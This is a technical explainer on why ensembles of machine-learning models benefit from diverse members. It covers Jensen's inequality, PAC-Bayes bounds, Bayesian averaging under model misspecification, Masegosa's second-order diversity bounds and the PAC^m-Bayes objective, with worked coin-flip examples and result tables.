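# Why ensembles need diverse members: PAC-Bayes bounds and model misspecification

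## What an ensemble is and what needs explaining

An ensemble is a group of trained models, called its members, that work on the same task, together with a rule that combines their predictions into one. The idea goes back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a jury of independent jurors, each right more often than wrong, reaches better verdicts as it grows, so long as the number of jurors stays odd. Economic forecasters took up averaging in the 1960s, and the 1990s brought most of the methods still in use, including bagging, boosting and the first work on combining neural networks. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) traces this history.

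Averaging five copies of the same model gives back the same model, so an ensemble's members have to differ in some way. Researchers agree on this but disagree about why the differences help and whether making the members differ more is a good idea.

### Models, losses and ways to combine predictions

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. In a neural network, θ holds all the connection weights. The model class is the set of all functions that settings of θ can produce. Training chooses θ using training data D, a list of n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each pairing an input x, such as a photograph, with its correct label y. The theory assumes that the examples come independently from one fixed source ν, which nobody observes directly.

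A loss function scores a prediction against the label, and lower is better. For numerical predictions, the squared loss is (y − prediction)². For classification, the 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. For models that output probabilities, the log-loss is −ln p(y | x, θ), where p(y | x, θ) is the probability the model gave to the observed y. A model that gave the true label a probability of 0.9 has a log-loss of 0.105. The loss rises to 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 and to 4.6 at 0.01, so the log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

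L̂(θ, D) is a model's average loss on the training data D, and L(θ) is its expected loss on a new example from the same source. The goal is a low L(θ), called the generalisation error. L̂ usually understates it because training picked θ to make L̂ small. In the extreme case, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has zero training error, whatever its error on new inputs. Researchers therefore estimate L(θ) on test data kept out of training. This estimate stays unbiased only while nobody uses the test data to choose between models, as Seldin (2026) emphasises in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*.

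An ensemble combines its members by giving each a weight. The weights form a probability distribution over models, written ρ, and E_ρ[…] means the average under ρ. Model averaging takes the ρ-weighted mean of the members' outputs. In a majority vote, each member picks one class, and the ensemble returns the class with the most total weight. *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa, 2021) pairs averaging with the squared loss and the log-loss, and majority vote with the 0/1 loss. The two rules can disagree. If three equally weighted members give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 in a two-class problem, the average is 0.57, so averaging picks A, but the vote picks B by two to one.

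### The plain deep ensemble

The usual recipe for ensembles of neural networks goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It trains M copies of one architecture, with M = 5 by default, and averages their predicted probabilities with equal weights of 1/M. Each copy starts from different random weights and trains separately on the full training set, in its own random order. The original recipe also included an optional step, training on slightly perturbed inputs, which the plain version omits. The main purpose was to get well-calibrated probabilities from networks that tend to be overconfident, more than to raise accuracy.

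This procedure doesn't explicitly encourage the members to differ, so their diversity comes only from the random start and the shuffling. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, an older method that trains each member on a random resample of the data, and found that it gave worse results. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data. Random forests, by contrast, benefit from deliberately limiting the data and features available to each decision tree. This makes the individual trees worse, but the forest gains more from the added variety than it loses in tree quality.

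Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimates, though they add that the lead narrows when the individual members are calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities are adjusted to match observed frequencies. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, list many attempts to build more diverse ensembles, few of which achieved more than a modest gain over this baseline. Any theory of why diversity matters has to explain both the success of deep ensembles and the small gains from most attempts to make them more diverse.

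### What averaging guarantees

One benefit of averaging needs no theory of learning at all. A function is convex if it curves upward like a bowl, and for such functions Jensen's inequality holds: the function's value at an average is never more than the average of its values. The squared loss and the log-loss are both convex in the prediction. Hence, on every single example,

loss of the averaged prediction ≤ average loss of the members.

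Take two members that give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their log-losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average to 0.399. The averaged prediction is 0.7, and its log-loss is 0.357. The difference is the Jensen gap, 0.0426 before rounding. Abe and colleagues use this gap as their measure of diversity, since it is zero exactly when all members predict the same thing (for a strictly convex loss) and grows as they move apart. By definition, then,

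ensemble loss = average member loss − Jensen gap.

Mattei and Garreau use the same inequality to prove that, under a convex loss, an ensemble of K members does at least as well on average as one of K − 1 if the members are interchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about their quality. Plain deep ensembles satisfy this condition. For losses that curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, such as the squared loss, the guaranteed improvement from each extra member is proportional to the variance of the members' predictions and shrinks as those predictions become more correlated.

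The guarantee fails for the 0/1 loss, which is not convex. Suppose an ensemble has three members and is tested on six examples. On each of the first three examples, a different pair of members is wrong, and on the last three, all members are right. Each member then errs on two of the six examples (33%), but the majority vote errs on three (50%). Mattei and Garreau saw a milder failure in an experiment on images of skin lesions, where they built ensembles by switching off random parts of one network. The log-loss fell steadily as they added members, but accuracy over the whole test set followed no clear trend.

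Even with a convex loss, the guarantee only compares the ensemble with its average member, which is a weak baseline. In the example above, the better member has a log-loss of 0.105 and the ensemble has 0.357, so using that member alone would be far better if we knew which one it was. If we add a second example on which the two members swap roles, giving probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, each member's average loss is 0.399 while the ensemble's is still 0.357, so the ensemble beats both. Jensen's inequality holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether an ensemble beats its best member. We still need to explain why ensembles of networks often do so in practice, and when we should expect it.

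### Priors, posteriors and wrong models

The explanations on offer draw on a few ideas from statistics. A prior, π, is a distribution over models fixed before anyone sees the data, whereas the weighting ρ may depend on the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far ρ has moved from π:

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(θ) ln( ρ(θ) / π(θ) ), summed over all models θ.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ and π are the same. Suppose π spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 models. Moving all the weight to one of them gives a larger divergence (ln 1,000, about 6.9) than spreading it evenly over ten (ln 100, about 4.6). If θ is continuous, the sum becomes an integral, and a ρ that puts all its weight on five exact points has infinite divergence from any smooth prior. Ortega and colleagues avoid this problem for deep ensembles by treating the set of possible parameter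 settings as finite.

Bayesian statistics weights each model θ by its posterior p(θ | D), which is proportional to the prior weight π(θ) times the probability that θ gave to the whole training set. Averaging all models' predictions with these weights yields the Bayesian model average. As data accumulate, this average tends to settle on a single model. If two models start with equal prior weight and differ in training log-loss by only 0.01 per example, then after 10,000 examples the better one has e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the other. For this reason Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described Bayesian model averaging as soft model selection, and contrasted it with ensembles, which combine models.

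Choosing one model is harmless if that model is right. A model class is misspecified when no single parameter setting reproduces the distribution that generated the data, and Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, takes this to be the normal case in machine learning. Suppose it rains on 70% of days and the class contains two weather models, one that always gives rain a probability of 90% and one that always gives it 50%. Both are wrong, with expected log-losses of 0.765 and 0.693. Their equal-weight average gives the correct 70% and has an expected log-loss of 0.611. The ensemble beats its best member here because the average lies outside the model class.

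Whether members are in the interpolation regime also matters for modern networks. In this regime, each member fits its training data almost perfectly, so training losses are close to zero and the members hardly differ on the training examples, though they may still disagree on new ones. Ortega and colleagues place ResNet20, a 20-layer image network, in or near this regime on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the much smaller LeNet5 outside it.

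### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on generalisation error that one can study without a test set. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The generic version, in the form that Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, and Masegosa both use, runs as follows. Fix a prior π, a constant c > 0 and a small failure probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, for every weighting ρ at once,

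E_ρ[L(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[L̂(θ, D)] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ψ ) / (c n).

In words, the members' average generalisation error is at most their average training loss plus a penalty divided by c times the number of examples. The penalty has three parts. KL(ρ‖π) grows as the weighting moves away from the prior. The term ln(1/δ) covers the chance of an unlucky sample and is about 3.0 for δ = 0.05. The last part, ψ, reflects how much training loss and true loss typically differ for models drawn from the prior. It depends on the unknown source ν, so we cannot compute it exactly, but it does not depend on ρ. If the loss is bounded, ψ has a known upper bound. The log-loss has no upper limit, so bounding ψ for it requires further assumptions about the data.

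The constant c sets the balance between training loss and penalty, and both large and small values have drawbacks. Germain and colleagues point out that with c = 1, the upper limit on ψ leaves a fixed amount in the bound regardless of the sample size n. Letting c shrink like 1/√n removes that amount but puts more weight on the KL term.

Seldin gives a related bound for the 0/1 loss in which every term is computable. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it adds about 2 percentage points to the average training error if ρ equals the prior. A KL divergence of 100 between ρ and the prior raises that to about 7 points, and a divergence of 10,000 raises it to about 71, which makes the bound too loose to be of much use.

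The most valuable part of the guarantee is that it holds for every weighting ρ at once, so it still applies to a weighting chosen after seeing the data. If it held only for each weighting separately, with a 5% chance of failure each time, it could fail on different data sets for different weightings. Someone who picked the weighting with the lowest training loss would then be quite likely to pick one for which the guarantee fails on this data set. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition based on one trial shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will hit the bullseye by accident. For a finite list of models, the classical remedy is to add up all the failure probabilities, which puts the logarithm of the number of models into the bound. As Alquier (2021) explains in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, the KL divergence replaces that logarithm and makes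 the argument work for infinite classes too.

The proof shows why one failure probability is enough for all weightings. For any function f of the model, E_ρ[f] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^f]. Let f be cn times the difference between a model's true loss and its training loss. The last term then depends on the prior and the data but not on ρ, so it is the same random number for every weighting. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its mean, bounds E_π[e^f] except with probability δ.

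The bound holds for any choice of ρ, including the one that minimises the right-hand side. Only the average training loss and the KL term depend on ρ, and the minimising ρ gives each model a weight proportional to π(θ) e^(−c n L̂(θ, D)). For the log-loss, e^(−n L̂) is the probability that the model gives to the training set, so with c = 1 the minimiser is the Bayesian posterior, as Germain and colleagues showed.

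The PAC-Bayes bound limits the average loss of the members, but an ensemble's users care about the loss of the averaged prediction. Under a convex loss, Jensen's inequality makes the ensemble's loss no larger than the members' average loss, so the bound covers the ensemble too, but it ignores the difference between the two losses, called the Jensen gap. Such a bound is first-order. It gives the same guarantee to any two weightings with the same average training loss and the same KL divergence, however much their members disagree. Second-order bounds subtract a term for the members' differences.

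### Four explanations

One view, which Masegosa develops from those second-order bounds, is that every model class is somewhat wrong and a mixture of different wrong models can come closer to the truth than any one of them. An older view is that members that err on different examples outvote one another's mistakes, so what matters is the tandem loss, which measures how often two members are wrong together. On the Bayesian view, which Gillis and Trappenberg trace to Wilson and Izmailov, networks trained from different random starts reach separate regions of high posterior probability, and averaging them approximates the Bayesian model average better than methods that explore one region. Abe and colleagues argue from experiments that in ensembles of large networks, the quality of the members matters more than their diversity, and that pushing the members to differ usually makes the ensemble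 worse.

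## The view that diversity makes up for a wrong model

First-order PAC-Bayes bounds leave out the Jensen gap. According to Masegosa, this omission is why Bayesian averaging is weak when the model class is wrong and why ensembles need members that disagree.

The members' average expected loss is E_ρ[L(θ)], as before. Masegosa writes CE(ρ), for cross-entropy, for the expected log-loss of the averaged prediction:

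CE(ρ) = E_ν[ −ln E_ρ[p(y | x, θ)] ].

By Jensen's inequality CE(ρ) is never larger than E_ρ[L(θ)], and the ideal weighting is the one with the lowest CE(ρ).

Masegosa illustrates the argument with two binomial models, and a biased coin gives a version that a reader can check by hand. The coin lands heads with probability 0.6. The class contains one model that gives heads a probability of 0.2 and another that gives it 0.8, so both are wrong. The 0.8 model has an expected log-loss of 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.4 × 1.609 = 0.778, and the 0.2 model has 1.055. Averaging their predictions with weight w on the 0.8 model and 1 − w on the 0.2 model gives heads a probability of 0.2 + 0.6w. At w = 2/3 this equals the true probability of 0.6, and the expected log-loss is 0.673, the lowest any prediction can achieve.

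### What the Bayesian posterior minimises

For the log-loss and c = 1, the Bayesian posterior minimises the first-order bound. Without the terms that do not depend on ρ, the bound has a second form that makes this plain:

E_ρ[L̂(θ, D)] + KL(ρ‖π)/n = KL(ρ‖p(θ | D))/n − (ln Z)/n.

Here Z is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior-weighted average of all the models gave to the training data, and it is fixed once the prior and the data are chosen. The first term on the right is zero only when ρ is the posterior, so the lowest value of the right side is −(ln Z)/n. Germain and colleagues concluded from this that a low PAC-Bayes bound goes together with a high marginal likelihood, which Bayesian statisticians already used to choose between model classes.

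Suppose ten flips of the coin give six heads and the two models start with equal weight. The 0.8 model gives those flips 16 times the probability that the 0.2 model does, so the posterior puts 16/17 of the weight, about 0.94, on the 0.8 model. The sum above is then 0.841, and the averaged prediction has an expected log-loss of 0.740. With all the weight on the 0.8 model, the sum is 0.847 and the loss is 0.778. With w = 2/3, the sum is 0.876 and the loss is 0.673. The weighting that predicts best therefore has the worst bound of the three.

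*A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) attributes the fault to the fact that standard PAC-Bayes bounds average the logarithms of the members' probabilities, while an ensemble's loss uses the logarithm of the average. The paper repairs the bounds by separately limiting the difference between these two quantities, called the Jensen gap, which it can do for a finite list of models whose log-losses have mild tails.

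### More data leads to a single model

In the coin example, more data makes the Bayesian average's predictions worse. Before any flips, the models have equal weights, so the average predicts 0.5, with a log-loss of 0.693. After ten flips with six heads, the log-loss is 0.740. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the 0.8 model has 4²⁰ (about a trillion) times the weight of the other. The average then predicts almost exactly 0.8, with a log-loss of 0.778.

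As n grows, the KL(ρ‖π)/n term in the PAC-Bayes bound shrinks, leaving only the weighted average of the members' log-losses. An average can't be lower than its smallest value, so the minimum puts all the weight on the model with the lowest expected log-loss, which Masegosa writes as θ*. A model's expected log-loss equals its KL divergence from the true distribution plus a constant, so θ* is also the model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence.

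Statisticians had proved versions of this result well before Masegosa used it. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed that the posterior concentrates near the KL-closest model even when the truth lies outside the class. The prior must put enough weight near that model, and the class must not be too complex for the amount of data. Together, these conditions determine how fast the posterior concentrates. Their later paper, *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, described the posterior's shape as it concentrates. A Bernstein–von Mises theorem states that the posterior of a parameter approaches a normal distribution around a single value. This still holds under misspecification in regular parametric models, but credible intervals no longer contain the target value as often as they should.

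Variational inference saves computation by replacing the posterior with the nearest member of a convenient family of distributions. Wang and Blei proved in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that this approximation, like the exact posterior, centres on the KL-closest parameter value.

Ties are an exception. If the coin is fair, the two models are equally good, and the posterior odds between them are 4 to the power of heads minus tails. After 100 flips, heads and tails typically differ by about ten, which gives odds of about a million to one, and chance decides which model gets nearly all the weight. The weighted average then has a log-loss of 0.916, though equal weights would have given the correct probability. Masegosa asserts in an appendix that any weighting with the lowest average loss puts weight only on models with identical predictions. That overlooks ties like this one,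 but the rest of the argument needs only the single model θ*.

People who combine statistical models already knew that Bayesian averaging turns into selection. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) states that when the truth is not among the candidates, Bayesian model averaging eventually selects the one candidate closest to it in KL divergence. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) adds that this sacrifices the extra expressiveness that a combination of models could offer. In the published reviews of Masegosa's paper, one reviewer also noted that the weakness was well known and asked for the more modest claim that the paper confirms it with a new tool. The tool does lead to a different remedy, though. Work on the "Safe Bayesian" method, for example, aims to make the posterior concentrate on the best model even under misspecification, whereas Masegosa attributes the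 poor predictions to concentration on one model.

### When a mixture can beat the best model

Masegosa proves that concentrating all the weight on the best single model, θ*, minimises CE(ρ) if and only if no weighted average of models is closer to the truth in KL divergence. A correctly specified class always meets this condition, because θ* then matches the truth and its divergence is zero. In the limit of unlimited data, averaging can therefore improve predictions only if the model class is wrong.

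Even when the model class is wrong, however, mixing two models doesn't help if both predictions fall on the same side of the truth. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, every mixture of the same two models still predicts between 0.2 and 0.8, so the best choice is to put all the weight on the 0.8 model. That gives a log-loss of 0.362, against 0.325 for predicting the true probability. Moving a tenth of the weight to the other model raises the loss to 0.406.

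McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) name these cases in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*. Misspecification is trivial if some single model does at least as well as every mixture, and non-trivial if some mixture does better than every single model. Convex recovery is the special case of non-trivial misspecification in which some mixture reproduces the truth exactly. If the two models give heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, a coin with a true heads probability of 0.6 allows convex recovery, and a coin at 0.9 is a trivial case.

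Their regression examples show the same effect in a less artificial setting. The model predicts a number from two inputs, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient, plus normal noise. In one version, the second coefficient is +2 for half of the observations and −2 for the other half. No single coefficient describes these data, but an equal mixture of two regressions describes them exactly. In another version, the coefficient flips sign in the same way and the noise has heavier tails than the model allows. A mixture then approximates the true distribution much better than any single regression, but not exactly.

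Whether averaging helps also depends on what the class lets the members vary. McLatchie and colleagues treat heavier-tailed noise on its own as a trivial case, but in a regression example of Masegosa's, averaging corrects for excess noise. The data scatter around a straight line with variance 5, while every model in the class is a straight line with noise variance 1. The Bayesian posterior concentrates on the best line, so its predictions have too little variance. If the intercept varies across members with variance 4, the averaged prediction has variance 1 + 4 = 5, which matches the data. Most members of this mixture are worse than the best line, but the variation among them makes up for the noise that no single model can represent.

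### A bound that subtracts the differences

The expected log-loss of the average, CE(ρ), depends on the unknown source ν, so nobody can minimise it directly. Masegosa instead looks for an upper bound on CE(ρ) that is tighter than E_ρ[L(θ)] and still leads to a PAC-Bayes bound.

Take a single example. Let p be the probability that a member gives to what happened, and let μ be the ρ-weighted average of p over the members. Taylor's theorem, applied to the logarithm around μ, gives

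ln p = ln μ + (p − μ)/μ − (p − μ)²/(2g²),

where g is some number between p and μ that differs from member to member. Averaging both sides over the members removes the middle term, because p − μ averages to zero. Rearranged, the result is

−ln μ = E_ρ[−ln p] − E_ρ[(p − μ)²/(2g²)].

The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction, and the first term on the right is the average loss of the members. The last term is therefore the Jensen gap, written exactly. The values of g are awkward to work with, but none of them can exceed m, the highest probability that any model in the class gives to this outcome. Putting m in place of g can only shrink the last term, so

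−ln μ ≤ E_ρ[−ln p] − Var_ρ(p)/(2m²),

where Var_ρ(p) is the variance of p across the members. The expectation over new examples then gives Masegosa's second-order bound:

CE(ρ) ≤ E_ρ[L(θ)] − V(ρ), with V(ρ) = E_ν[ Var_ρ(p)/(2m²) ].

The diversity term V(ρ) is zero when all the members make the same predictions and positive otherwise. The right-hand side is an oracle bound, meaning it depends on the unknown source ν.

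The derivation needs m to be finite. This always holds for classification, because a classifier's probabilities never exceed 1. It can fail for probability densities, since the peak of a normal density grows without limit as its variance shrinks. For normal models, Masegosa therefore allows only variances above some fixed minimum.

Becker (2012), in *The Variance Drain and Jensen's Inequality*, followed Hölder's ideas to write the Jensen gap in terms of the variance. Becker used the formula to re-examine a rule of thumb that the arithmetic average of financial returns exceeds their geometric average by about half their variance. For an ensemble, the corresponding gap is between the log of the members' average probability and the average of their log probabilities.

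Replacing every g by the same m wastes part of the gap. Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, found a better factor. They solve the Taylor formula for the coefficient of (p − μ)² instead of limiting g. For the logarithm, this coefficient falls as p rises, so its smallest value occurs at p = m. The factor 1/(2m²) then becomes

h(m, μ) = (ln μ − ln m)/(m − μ)² + 1/(μ(m − μ)),

which is never smaller. In a test of their own, Liao and Berg drew 100 random numbers between 10 and 100 and compared the arithmetic with the geometric mean. The true ratio was 1.154. Their factors placed it between 1.075 and 1.331, while the simpler version gave limits of 1.034 and 21.7. Masegosa's tighter diversity term, V_T(ρ), uses h(m, μ) in place of 1/(2m²).

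How much of the gap each version captures depends on the size of the probabilities. The two members that give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 have a Jensen gap of 0.0426. With m = 1, the value Masegosa's algorithms use for classification, the simple term subtracts 0.020 and the tighter one 0.032. If the members instead give the true label probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, the gap is 0.553, more than ten times as large, because the logarithm is steep near zero. The simple term then subtracts only 0.001, because the variance of two such small numbers is tiny, and the tighter term still subtracts 0.032. Both versions understate the benefit most on examples where every member does badly and averaging spares the ensemble a severe penalty.

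### Why the second-order choice is never worse

Let ρ₂ be a weighting that minimises the second-order oracle bound, and let δ* be the weighting that puts everything on the best single model θ*. Masegosa's proof that ρ₂ predicts at least as well as δ* takes three steps. The second-order inequality holds for every weighting, so

CE(ρ₂) ≤ E_ρ₂[L(θ)] − V(ρ₂).

Because ρ₂ minimises the right-hand side over all weightings, the right-hand side is no larger at ρ₂ than at δ*. A single model has no diversity, so at δ* the right-hand side equals L(θ*), which is also CE(δ*). Hence CE(ρ₂) ≤ CE(δ*). The proof requires only that the variance term is zero for a single model and that the bound holds with it, so it also works for V_T. When no mixture can beat θ*, as with the 0.9 coin, the two losses are equal.

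For the coin at 0.6, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Both models give their favoured outcome a probability of 0.8, so m = 0.8 for heads and tails alike. The variance of the members' probabilities is 0.36w(1 − w), and V(ρ) = 0.36w(1 − w)/(2 × 0.64) = 0.281w(1 − w). The bound is

1.055 − 0.277w − 0.281w(1 − w),

and its minimum is at w = 0.993. The averaged prediction is then 0.796, and its log-loss is 0.772, an improvement of 0.005 on the best single model. With the tighter term, the minimum moves to about w = 0.82.

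| Weighting | Weight on the 0.8 model | Predicted probability of heads | Expected log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1 | 0.800 | 0.778 |
| Minimum of the simple second-order bound | 0.993 | 0.796 | 0.772 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Minimum of the tighter bound | about 0.82 | 0.693 | about 0.692 |
| Best mixture | 2/3 | 0.600 | 0.673 |

The simple bound recovers about a twentieth of the possible gain. At the best mixture the Jensen gap is 0.197, but the simple diversity term subtracts only 0.0625 of it, so the best mixture looks worse than the 0.8 model alone, with a bound of 0.808 against 0.778. Equal weights, which need no optimisation, do nearly as well here as the tighter bound.

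Even the small gain from the simple bound depends on the coin's heads probability being 0.6. Moving a little weight from the better model to the worse one raises the average loss by 0.277 per unit of weight and the diversity term by 0.281, so the bound barely improves. At a heads probability of 0.61, the average loss rises by 0.305 per unit instead. The simple bound is then lowest for the single model, although the best mixture would cut the log-loss from 0.764 to 0.669. The tighter bound is lowest with some mixing up to a heads probability of about 0.73, and mixing reduces the log-loss up to 0.8. Masegosa leaves open when, in general, the second-order choice is strictly better than the single model.

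### From the oracle bound to an ensemble trained on data

The remaining step replaces the unknown source ν by the training data. The PAC-Bayes proof works with a plain average under ρ, whereas the diversity term contains the square of an average, since Var_ρ(p) = E_ρ[p²] − (E_ρ[p])². Masegosa gets around this by drawing two models, θ and θ′, independently from ρ and giving the pair a joint loss on each example:

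−ln p_θ − (p_θ² − p_θ p_θ′)/(2m²),

where p_θ is the probability that model θ gives to what happened. Averaged over pairs and examples, this equals E_ρ[L(θ)] − V(ρ). The ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem now applies to pairs of models, with a pair drawn from π as the prior. A pair has twice the KL divergence of a single draw, and a rescaled constant absorbs the factor of two. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ at once,

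CE(ρ) ≤ E_ρ[L̂(θ, D)] − V̂(ρ, D) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ½ ln(1/δ) + ½ψ′ ) / (c n).

V̂ is the diversity term computed on the training data, and ψ′ corresponds to ψ in the first-order bound. This construction does not work for the tighter term, because its factor h(m, μ) depends on μ and therefore on the whole weighting. Masegosa had no PAC-Bayes bound for the tighter term, and the algorithm that uses it is justified only by the oracle inequality.

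An ensemble of M members with equal weights is a special case of ρ. Like Ortega and colleagues, Masegosa keeps its KL term finite with a prior on a finite set, here the parameter settings that a computer can store with a fixed number of bits. For M distinct members θ₁, …, θ_M the divergence becomes

KL(ρ‖π) = −(1/M) Σ ln π(θⱼ) − ln M.

One reviewer of Masegosa's paper objected to priors of this kind, arguing that an ensemble restricted to a list of points can be no better than the points on the list. The objection would be serious for a short list, but here the list can hold every network the computer can represent, and training never leaves it. The drawback is that the KL term can be enormous for a large network.

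With the constants removed and c = 1, the quantity to minimise is

(1/M) Σ L̂(θⱼ, D) − V̂(ρ, D) − (1/(nM)) Σ ln π(θⱼ).

Without V̂, the objective separates into M identical problems, one for each member. Masegosa points out that M copies of the single best-fitting model then solve it. The ln M in the divergence does give distinct members a small advantage, but with five members and 50,000 training examples it amounts to about 0.00003 in log-loss. First-order theory therefore gives practically no reason to prefer five different networks to five copies of one. With V̂, a member that fits slightly worse can lower the objective if its predictions differ enough from those of the others, and the bound determines how much difference is enough to make up for the worse fit.

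The bound holds for every weighting at once, so it also applies to ensembles that nobody trained with this objective, including plain deep ensembles. Masegosa suggests that random starting points are key to making the members of deep ensembles diverse, and offers this as an alternative to the Bayesian account of why these ensembles work. The derivation doesn't test this hypothesis. V̂ also measures disagreement on the training data, where interpolating networks hardly disagree. Two members that give a training label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 contribute 0.00005 to the diversity term, however much they disagree on new inputs.

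The guarantee that ρ₂ is never worse than the best single model holds for the oracle bound, where ν is known. On real data, a learner minimises the training version of the bound, and only the upper limit carries over, including the penalty and the unknown ψ′. Masegosa fixes c at 1 to keep the link with Bayesian statistics. Tuning c would require either a limit on ψ′, which is available only under strong assumptions, or a separate validation set. The first reviewer quoted above also noted that such bounds are informative only when extreme losses are rare, which in the reviewer's judgment essentially limits them to classification and a fairly narrow range of regression models.

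McLatchie and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*. They count the method among the earliest attempts to build a posterior for prediction, but argue that it makes two approximations. It replaces the true Jensen gap with the variance term, and the full set of weightings with a convenient family of distributions. Their guarantees of better prediction than the Bayesian posterior do not extend to methods with these approximations. A follow-up by McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, adds that the errors of the variational versions are hard to understand or control. In the coin example, which has only two models and so needs no convenient family, the variance term alone loses most of the possible gain before any data enter. McLatchie and colleagues remove that loss by dropping the variance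 term and scoring the averaged prediction directly.

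## Training on the error of the averaged prediction

Training on the log-loss of the averaged prediction avoids the variance term that made the second-order bound lose much of the available gain. *PAC^m-Bayes* (Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon, 2022) gives a PAC-Bayes guarantee for this approach by averaging over m models drawn at random from the weighting ρ.

### Averaging m sampled models

Draw θ₁, …, θ_m independently from ρ and score their equal-weight average on each example:

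−ln( (1/m) Σ p(y | x, θⱼ) ).

G_m(ρ) is the expected value of this loss over the draws and over new examples, and Ĝ_m(ρ, D) is the same quantity on the training data. When m = 1, G_m is the members' average loss, E_ρ[L(θ)]. As m grows, G_m approaches CE(ρ), the loss of the full averaged prediction.

The proof starts from Jensen's inequality. An average of m random draws equals the full average in expectation, but it is noisy, and under a convex loss the noise can only raise the expected loss. Hence CE(ρ) ≤ G_m(ρ). Morningstar and colleagues then treat each group of m models as a single model and apply the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem to groups. A group of m independent draws has m times the KL divergence of one draw, but the theorem now divides the penalty by c·m·n instead of c·n, so m cancels from the KL term. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ at once,

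CE(ρ) ≤ Ĝ_m(ρ, D) + KL(ρ‖π)/(c n) + ln(1/δ)/(c m n) + ψ_m.

Ĝ_m can't rise as m grows. The average of three predictions equals the average of their three pairwise averages, so by Jensen's inequality its loss is at most the average of their losses. Each pair consists of two independent draws from ρ, so Ĝ₃ ≤ Ĝ₂, and the same step gives Ĝ_{m+1} ≤ Ĝ_m for every m. Mattei and Garreau use this idea to prove that extra ensemble members help under a convex loss.

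The biased coin example shows how quickly this closes the gap. If we know the true heads probability is 0.6, we can ignore the penalty and choose the weighting with the lowest G_m.

| Sampled models (m) | Weight on the 0.8 model | Predicted probability of heads | Expected log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.686 | 0.690 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.620 | 0.674 |
| Unlimited | 2/3 | 0.600 | 0.673 |

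Two draws do about as well here as the tighter second-order bound, and four draws come close to the best mixture. But with two draws, the objective chooses the 0.8 model alone once the true heads probability exceeds 0.66, although mixing would help up to 0.8. With four draws, this happens above 0.73.

The remainder ψ_m works against a large m. Like ψ in the first-order bound, it doesn't depend on ρ, but it does depend on m. If no model's log-loss fluctuates across examples more than a normal variable with standard deviation s would, Morningstar and colleagues show that

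ψ_m ≤ ½ s² c m + (1 + 1/(c m)) ln m.

With s = c = 1, this limit is 0.5 for one model, 3.7 for four and 10.9 for sixteen, and more training data does not reduce it. Making c proportional to 1/m slows the growth to ln m but multiplies the KL penalty by m. These figures are upper limits, so the true remainder may rise more slowly. Still, the theorem justifies training on Ĝ_m only for a fixed m and does not show which m is best. Morningstar and colleagues expect most users to keep m at or below 50, and they recommend tuning c by cross-validation, which tests on data held out from training.

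### Tests on deliberately wrong models

The code differs from standard variational Bayes in one line, which takes the logarithm of the sampled models' average probability instead of averaging their log probabilities. Morningstar and colleagues first tried this on five observations from a mixture of two well-separated normal distributions, using a model class that contains only single normals of fixed width. The Bayesian posterior's predictions had a KL divergence of 9.6 bits from the truth, which would rise to 10.0 with unlimited data. Training on the error of the averaged prediction reduced the divergence to 0.5 bits without a KL penalty and 0.38 with one.

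Three regression tasks followed, each with 10,000 training points and a small neural network that assumed normal noise of a fixed size. In the first, a sinusoid, the real noise was larger than the model assumed. In the second, the size of the noise varied with the input. In the third, each outcome fell near one of two mirror-image curves, chosen at random. The table gives the KL divergence between the true distribution and the learned predictions, with m = 100 for PAC^m.

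| Task | Standard variational Bayes | Masegosa's tighter objective | PAC^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoid | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Uneven noise | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Mixture | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

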